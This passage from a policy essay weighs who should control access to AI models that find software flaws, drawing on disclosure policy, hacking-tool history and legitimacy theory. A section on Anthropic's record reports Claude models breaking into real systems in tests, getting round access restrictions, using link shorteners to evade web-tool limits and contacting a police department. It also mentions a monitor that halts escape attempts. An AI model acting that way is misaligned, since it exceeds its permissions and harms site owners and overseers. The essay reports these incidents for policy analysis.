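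Andi Wilson, a policy analyst, welcomed the charter in New America's *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017). But the charter is only a policy, and a bill to write the process into law never passed. The government later said that it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it had kept, so outsiders cannot tell whether it discloses nearly all the flaws or keeps the best ones.

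AI models could overwhelm a board that decides whether to disclose security flaws if its process was built for a few dozen difficult cases. If an agency used a model to find 1,000 flaws and the board spent ten minutes on each, the board would need 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. It might be tempted to decide by category or let another model sort the flaws. One remedy would be to disclose every flaw automatically unless an agency argued for an exception, so that the board could spend its time on cases where secrecy might be worth the risk.

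The American process is the precedent that applies most directly to the list of unfixed flaws that an AI developer builds up. Anthropic already faces a version of the board's choice, though it doesn't spy on foreign governments and has committed to disclosure deadlines. Outsiders should copy the requirement to consider the people who use the software. The process's secrecy and lack of an outside reviewer are good reasons not to copy the rest.

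### Attack tools that anyone can download

In April 1995 two programmers, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema, released a free program called SATAN, short for Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks. It scanned the computers on a network for well-known weaknesses and explained how to fix them. Previously, people had to know what to look for, but SATAN let anyone with a web browser scan a network and get a list of its weaknesses.

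The dispute over SATAN resembled the one over the Mythos announcement. Critics feared that teenagers would use SATAN to break into banks, and Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics because of it. Supporters answered that intruders already knew the weaknesses it looked for, but administrators did not. The predicted wave of break-ins never came. Government security staff in California released a free program that detected SATAN scans, and many administrators ran SATAN on their own networks before someone else could.

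Making a tool public did not mean that defenders used it, though. In late 1996 Farmer surveyed about 1,700 prominent sites, including banks and newspapers, and judged that an intruder could break into more than 60 per cent of them. Most of their owners could have found the problems with his free program, which had been available for over a year and a half. Open access to an AI model would likewise leave hospitals exposed if they have nobody to run it or act on its findings.

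Metasploit, which the researcher HD Moore released in 2003, went further than earlier scanning tools by including working exploits. A tester chooses a target, an exploit and what to do after getting in, and the program carries out the attack. Intruders use it too, but it is now a standard part of a security tester's training. Defenders can also convince managers that a flaw is urgent by showing them what an attacker could do with it, such as take over the payroll server.

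Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool released in 2012, imitates a skilled intruder who is already inside a network. Its maker, Fortra, screens buyers, but criminals obtained the tool anyway by removing its copy protection. In 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and a health security group obtained an American court order against servers running illegal copies. Microsoft said that ransomware linked to such copies had featured in more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Two years later Fortra reported that the number of illegal copies it saw had fallen by 80 per cent. Enforcement helped, but screening buyers had not prevented the earlier attacks.

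### Which comparison fits AI models best

The table compares the precedents with AI models that stay on their developers' servers and with models whose weights anyone can download.

| | What is scarce | How easily it copies | Can others detect its use? | Do defenders need it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Hardly at all | Usually | No | Governments, under a treaty |
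| Pathogens | Samples, laboratories and skill | Grows in a laboratory | Often only once people fall ill | Yes, for vaccines and tests | US officials, after FBI checks |
| Encryption | Almost nothing | Perfectly | Yes, but nearly everyone uses it | Yes, above all | US officials until 2000, now mostly users |
| Intrusion software | Skilled developers | Perfectly | Sometimes | Yes, for testing | Each exporting country |
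| Secret flaws | Knowledge of the flaw | As fast as people can talk | Rarely | Yes, to fix them | Government agencies |
| Testing tools | Very little | Perfectly | Often, from known traces | Yes | The seller, or nobody |
| Model on its developer's servers | Chips, expertise and the weights | Perfectly, but only if the weights leak | Yes, by the developer | Yes | The developer, increasingly with the US government |
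| Open-weight model | Computing power to run it | Perfectly | Rarely | Yes | Nobody, once it is out |

Penetration-testing tools, especially Cobalt Strike, are the closest precedent for AI that finds security flaws. They do the same job for testers and criminals, they can be copied for free, and Cobalt Strike's seller tries to screen out malicious customers. Their history suggests that releasing such AI is unlikely to bring down the internet, and that screening users is unlikely to keep it from criminals. The release of SATAN, an early vulnerability scanner, did not bring down the internet, and criminals obtained Cobalt Strike despite the seller's screening.

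SATAN, Metasploit and Cobalt Strike are imperfect precedents for AI because they mostly package weaknesses and methods that experts already know. Defenders can study these tools, learn what traces they leave and install the relevant patches. An AI model finds new flaws and can write a different exploit for each victim, so studying one attack helps defenders much less with the next. SATAN's harmless release is therefore only weak evidence that releasing an unrestricted model would also be harmless.

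A model on its developer's servers is also easier to control than Cobalt Strike, because customers never receive a copy. Civilian GPS used to work similarly. The US military runs the satellites, and until 2000 it deliberately limited the public signal's accuracy to about the length of a football field. In *GPS and the Limits of Control*, Porteous and Kaplan (2026) ask what lessons AI policy can draw from this arrangement, which gave everyone a useful service and kept the best version for the military.

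The GPS restriction did not work well, because a station at a known location can measure the signal's error and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard built a network of such stations for ships, so one part of the government was paying to undo a restriction that another part had imposed. People who want a better service than the provider allows will look for a way around the limits, and users of a filtered AI model can already switch to an open-weight one.

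Training a model takes large computing resources, so at that stage it resembles an industrial product. Only a few companies can compete, officials know where they are, and inspectors could learn something useful by counting chips as they count nuclear material. After training, the developer can guard the weights as a laboratory guards a pathogen, by limiting who has access and checking what they do. Once the weights are public, encryption is a better comparison because they can spread quickly. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) identifies this speed as the key difference between AI and nuclear technology.

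Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. Large data centres are one candidate, because running thousands of copies of a strong model takes a lot of hardware, though finding a single exploit to use against one hospital does not.

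*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Vermeer, who compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering and found that none of them fits it perfectly. In practice, the best precedent for a given ability also changes within months. In April 2026 officials could reasonably have treated Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits like a pathogen kept in a locked freezer. By late August, when an open-weight model nearly matched that skill, the same rules would mainly have slowed defenders who obeyed them. The US government did not lift its limits on encryption until 2000, years after strong products were available abroad. A licence for an AI model could outlive its purpose in the same way unless officials have to justify it again every few months.

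## What would make a gatekeeper legitimate

Any gatekeeper will sometimes refuse people who would have used the model well. Whether those people have good reason to accept the refusal depends on how the gatekeeper decided and whether it had any right to decide.

Suppose the two volunteers who maintain the medical scan library have forty unread reports of flaws. They apply for access that would let them write exploits, since a working exploit would show which reports are urgent. The developer turns them down because they have no registered company or security certificates. A large company that sells a competing library has had access for months.

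The refusal may be correct, since someone who stole a volunteer's laptop could use the exploits against hospitals. But the volunteers can't tell whether the developer refused because of that risk or to protect its customer's sales.

### Two tests from other fields

Health insurers face a similar problem because they can't pay for every treatment that might help. In 1997 Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed a standard for insurers' decisions, "accountability for reasonableness". *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, a plan for a study of English health authorities, explains the premise that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles. Two doctors may never agree on whether an expensive drug should go to the sickest patient or to the one it would help most. Both might still accept a decision if they can see the reasons for it and challenge them.

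*Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, describes the four conditions. Publicity means anyone can see the decisions and the reasons for them. Relevance means the reasons rest on evidence and principles that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on the decision. Fair-minded people are those who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other. Appeals means people can challenge a decision and get it changed. Enforcement means someone inside or outside the institution makes sure the other three conditions are met.

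Having no safe place to store exploits would be a relevant reason for refusing the volunteers, and one they could do something about. The fact that their library takes sales from the gatekeeper's customer would be irrelevant.

A gatekeeper could meet all four conditions and still make bad decisions, because fair-minded people can give the same reasons different weight. The conditions also don't specify who should decide. *Who decides who goes first?*, a 2025 article on rationing in health care, suggests choosing the decision-maker by how well each candidate could meet the requirements of a fair decision.

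The second test, from the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, is whether an institution has the right to rule, meaning to make rules and back them with penalties or rewards. Their paper *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) distinguishes having this right from being widely believed to have it. An opinion poll could therefore show whom the public trusts to grant access, but not who ought to grant it.

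They propose three criteria:

- **Minimal moral acceptability:** the institution does not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights.
- **Comparative benefit:** it provides something people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
- **Integrity:** it does not depart badly from its own procedures and goals.

The United Nations' Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for food, lacked integrity. More than half the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and UN bodies did not follow their own accountability rules.

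An institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of these criteria it meets and the more fully it meets them. Outsiders often can't check directly whether it meets them, so Buchanan and Keohane also require it to be open to outside critics. They compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car.

They wrote the test for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, and they also require the continuing consent of democratic states. That requirement fits a company badly, since no firm needs a foreign parliament's consent to turn away a customer. But Keohane later adapted the standard to places that lack both strong government and a genuine democratic public. Access to AI models is a somewhat similar case, because one company's decisions affect people in nearly every country and no electorate includes them all.

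The table applies Daniels and Sabin's conditions to the volunteers' refusal.

| Who decides | Public reasons | Relevant reasons | Appeal | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It publishes its requirements | Mostly about security, but outsiders can't rule out commercial motives | A new application to the same company | Mainly the company's own promises |
| US government | It keeps its framework secret | Outsiders can't tell | A lawsuit | Courts and Congress |
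| Independent body | Its founders could require them | Likely, if its members gain nothing from the result | A separate panel | Only if developers have to obey |
| Nobody (open release) | There are no refusals to explain | There are no refusals to explain | None for people whom the release harms | None |

### Why the developer might decide well

In April 2026 Anthropic was probably the only organisation that could have rationed Mythos Preview. Its engineers had tested the model and knew what it could do. The company could withhold the model without waiting for a law, whereas the United States took more than eight years to produce a workable rule on intrusion software. Because the model runs on servers Anthropic controls, the company can also watch for misuse and cut users off.

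Anthropic therefore did well on comparative benefit at first. The obvious alternatives were to give the model to everyone or to no other defenders.

The first criterion does not count heavily against Anthropic either. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", or assuming that an institution has a duty just because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. The company could easily give the volunteers access, but that alone doesn't make its refusal a serious injustice.

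The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, offers another defence of limiting access to a small group. Its article includes the prompts that its text answers, so a language model apparently wrote much of it, but the argument is worth considering. Finding flaws has become easy, while checking that a patch works still takes people who know the code. Apple can judge a change to its own operating system better than any outsider. Glasswing brought such people together when few others could use the model.

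By the same argument, the volunteers belong in the group, because nobody knows the scan library better and the hospital suppliers that use it depend on their judgement.

### A seller that rations its own product

A developer has commercial reasons to treat applicants differently. A bank that gets access may become a large customer, but the volunteers will bring in almost no money and could cause an embarrassing theft. The developer loses nothing by refusing them, even if a hospital later suffers because nobody fixed the volunteers' library.

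Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that Glasswing might break competition law in two ways. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids companies to combine in ways that restrain trade. Glasswing's members share technical information in private, which could lead them to behave alike in the market. They also get a tool their competitors can't have, which a court might treat as a joint refusal to deal with outsiders.

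Singh worries that Google could use Mythos to secure its browser while smaller competitors waited, leaving them easier targets once the model became public. This was partly wrong, because Mozilla also had Mythos Preview and used it to fix hundreds of flaws in Firefox. The worry applies better to security companies. CrowdStrike had access from April, but most small testing firms could not apply until October.

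The legal argument depends on who refused access. Section 1 covers agreements between companies, and a company that picks its customers by itself has generally not made one. If Anthropic drew up the list alone, the members did not jointly refuse anybody. The concern about shared information applies either way.

Singh suggests that Anthropic ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which officials state whether they would challenge a planned collaboration. The department issued several for medical suppliers during the Covid pandemic, so the process can be quick. A letter could limit what members share and how long they have exclusive access, and could stop members from using the model to improve products they sell. But it would give the volunteers no way to appeal, and it would come from an administration that has been fighting with Anthropic.

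The developer also has more than one job. In the bug bounty market, as the Internet Governance Project points out, a researcher finds the flaw, a separate platform sorts the reports and the supplier writes the patch. Anthropic finds flaws, manages their disclosure and decides who may use the model. It might send the volunteers ten reports about their library while refusing them access to the model that would help them check the reports. Whether they thought the reports were poor or the refusal unfair, they would have to complain to the same company.

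### Anthropic's record

When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be a better home for large security projects like it. Six months later, Anthropic replaced Glasswing with a scheme in which it still makes the decisions, though it shares those for the top tier with the US government. Anthropic deserves credit for acknowledging the problem, but the volunteers still have no independent body to turn to.

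The company's handling of its own accidents is better evidence of integrity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case to the three in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. In all four, Claude had been told it was in a simulation. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth case. The company came across it in August while preparing files for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

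Anthropic looked at files it had missed because it had to show the records to an outsider, METR. METR did not have to discover anything itself. Anthropic also published a full account, including that its first search had failed.

On 9 October the company reported more misbehaviour, this time in everyday internal use as well as tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server. It had also submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got round restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which Claude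 Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, told the agencies and briefed the White House. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Three days before the report, it had announced a new access scheme that requires outside testers who write exploits to restrict what their machines can connect to. The company had been asking its customers for more caution than it had shown in its own tests. Anthropic has since built a filter that alerts a person and stops a model in real time if the model tries to escape a test.

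Outsiders know most of this because Anthropic told them. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, acknowledged the weakness of that arrangement in a September essay, writing that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took the remark as proof that a long report may be incomplete.

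On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

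Amodei argues that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Investors did not seem to mind this time, since the shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of what a delay will cost. Mowshowitz says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment and sometimes doesn't (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Lifland calls the plan a step in the right direction but wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

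The two November measures affect unequal access differently. Delaying training holds back everyone, including Anthropic's own staff, while pausing general release holds back only the public, because the company's engineers can keep using a finished model. During a pause, a refusal matters more to the volunteers because they can't fall back on a filtered version of the newest model.

### When a government decides

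A government has a better claim to decide than a company because it answers to voters and courts. But if the volunteers live in Portugal, they have no vote in the United States. Buchanan and Keohane warn that democracies tend to disregard the interests of foreigners, and make a similar point about the World Bank, which has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors.

Secrecy is a harder problem. If an American spy agency believed that a contributor to the scan library worked for a hostile state, that would be a highly relevant reason to refuse the volunteers, but publishing it could expose the agency's source.

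A government can partly meet the publicity condition without publishing such evidence. Britain uses security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, in some terrorism and immigration cases. They see the secret evidence and argue for the person affected, who doesn't see it. With a special advocate, the volunteers still wouldn't learn the full reason, but someone on their side could test it.

### An independent body

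The developer could run the model and check identities while an independent panel set the criteria for access and heard appeals. The panel might include software maintainers, hospital staff and security specialists from several countries. If the developer had refused the volunteers because they weren't part of a company, the panel might let an established open-source foundation vouch for them. If the developer was worried about theft, the panel might let the volunteers build exploits on the developer's machines but not download them.

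An appeals panel's workload looks manageable, although people often expect such bodies to be too slow. Suppose 200,000 organisations applied in a year, the developer refused 5 per cent, and half of those appealed. The panel would have 5,000 cases. At four hours each, they would take 20,000 hours, or about twelve people working full time. The panel would not need a large bureaucracy, though hiring might be difficult because AI companies want the same experts.

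Getting developers to obey is more difficult. For Buchanan and Keohane, accountability requires standards, information and the ability to penalize those who fall short. A panel that relied on Anthropic for funding and information would have only the standards. A treaty could give it real power, but the United States would have to let foreigners overrule decisions about American models, which seems unlikely after its June order. Chinese developers might also stay outside the treaty.

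A more modest version could start with sharing information. Singh points to plans for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where companies would exchange threat warnings, supervised by the Department of Homeland Security. The Internet Governance Project thinks Glasswing itself could become a lasting network if it sorted out duplicate discoveries and helped members check patches. Either could get useful findings to the volunteers sooner, but wouldn't give them a right of appeal.

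### The case for open release

If anyone could download the model, nobody could deny the volunteers access. They would get it on the same day as their competitor, could keep their findings on their own machines, and would not lose access because of a US government order. Open release would end the gatekeeper's power to decide who gets help with their defences, which an appeals panel could not do.

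Critics of restriction also suspect that companies exaggerate the danger. Singh recalls that OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early language model, because it might be too dangerous, and that the large-scale harm people feared did not follow its release. The comparison is weak because GPT-2 could only produce text, while Mythos Preview wrote working exploits in tests by several outside groups.

Even with open release, someone has to decide to publish the weights. That choice affects everyone, and nobody can reverse it. A patient whose hospital closes after an attack had no more say in that choice than the volunteers had in being refused access. Buchanan and Keohane want institutions to be able to revise even their basic goals as people learn more, which isn't possible once a model is published.

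The argument for release becomes much stronger once an open-weight model can do the same things, and the Internet Governance Project expects the club model to become untenable for this reason. Now that GLM-5.3 is available, a refusal based only on what Mythos Preview could do would be hard to defend. A refusal would be easier to defend for Anthropic's newer models if they are still well ahead.

A developer could relax its filters on an ability once independent tests find that an open-weight model has it. This would help the volunteers while letting the developer keep its weights private and watch for misuse. But under this rule, the least careful developer would determine when all the others relax their filters.

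### Rules for whoever decides

In June Amodei called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted their release "blocked or reversed" if the models did not meet high safety standards. A licensing law could apply the same rules to every developer, replacing letters to one company and requests to another.

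Licences could also protect the companies that already have them, since a large developer can pay for months of testing more easily than a new one. Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to its own advantage. Requiring licences only for models above a measured level of hacking ability would spare most small developers. The law would also have to change quickly, and Amodei describes political institutions as slow.

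**Published criteria.** If a gatekeeper publishes its criteria, the volunteers can find out what they still need to qualify, but criminals can also use the criteria to prepare a convincing application. This is a reason to ask for evidence that is hard to fake, such as a public record of flaws found and fixed, and to keep fraud-detection methods secret. Publishing the number of applicants refused, broken down by the applicants' size and country, would also help outsiders spot favouritism without exposing anyone's application.

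**Appeals.** An appeal gives both honest and dishonest applicants a second chance. In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, the first check wrongly refused 499 honest people, stopped 19 criminals and let one through. Suppose everyone it refused appeals, and the second review makes mistakes at the same rate. It would admit about 474 of the honest applicants and one more criminal, doubling the number of criminals with access to two.

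Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage one more criminal could do with the tool. It probably is for a tool that helps people check patches, but it may not be for one that can attack power grids. The real benefit would also be smaller, because a second reviewer would often see the same limited evidence as the first.

**Outside audit.** Amodei's November essay proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. They could check whether the company's stated reason for refusing the volunteers matches its internal messages. But every evaluator is another person who could leak a model or a list of flaws. Evaluators who need the company's goodwill may also hesitate to criticise it. A regulator could reduce that dependence by choosing the evaluators and paying them from a fee on all developers.

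A publicly funded laboratory could run the strongest models for people who can't get access to them. It would search the scan library for flaws, confirm the serious ones and send the volunteers tested patches. This might help the volunteers more than access would, since they have little time to use the models themselves. But the laboratory would hold another list of unfixed flaws that somebody could steal. It could limit this danger by scanning projects only as fast as their maintainers can fix the flaws, and by deleting each finding once the patch is out.

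**Limits on the developer's own use.** Even if all the rules so far worked perfectly, the developer's engineers could still have the unrestricted model. Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The wait is meant to slow AI development and would not stop an engineer from quietly collecting exploits. Requiring two people to approve turning off the filters, and keeping records that staff can't alter, would do more to prevent that.

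A single approval could cover a whole series of tests, so researchers who often need an unfiltered model at short notice need not face long delays. A company that adopts such rules on its own may still fall behind competitors that don't, which is a good reason to put the rules into law.

Lawsuits could add some pressure. Amodei argues, in passages Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, that AI companies should pay for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with AI regulations. But liability would push a gatekeeper towards refusing people. If a thief got access and attacked a hospital, the hospital might sue the developer that had approved the thief. It would have a hard time blaming the developer for turning down the volunteers, even if the attack succeeded because they could not tell which of their forty reports was urgent.
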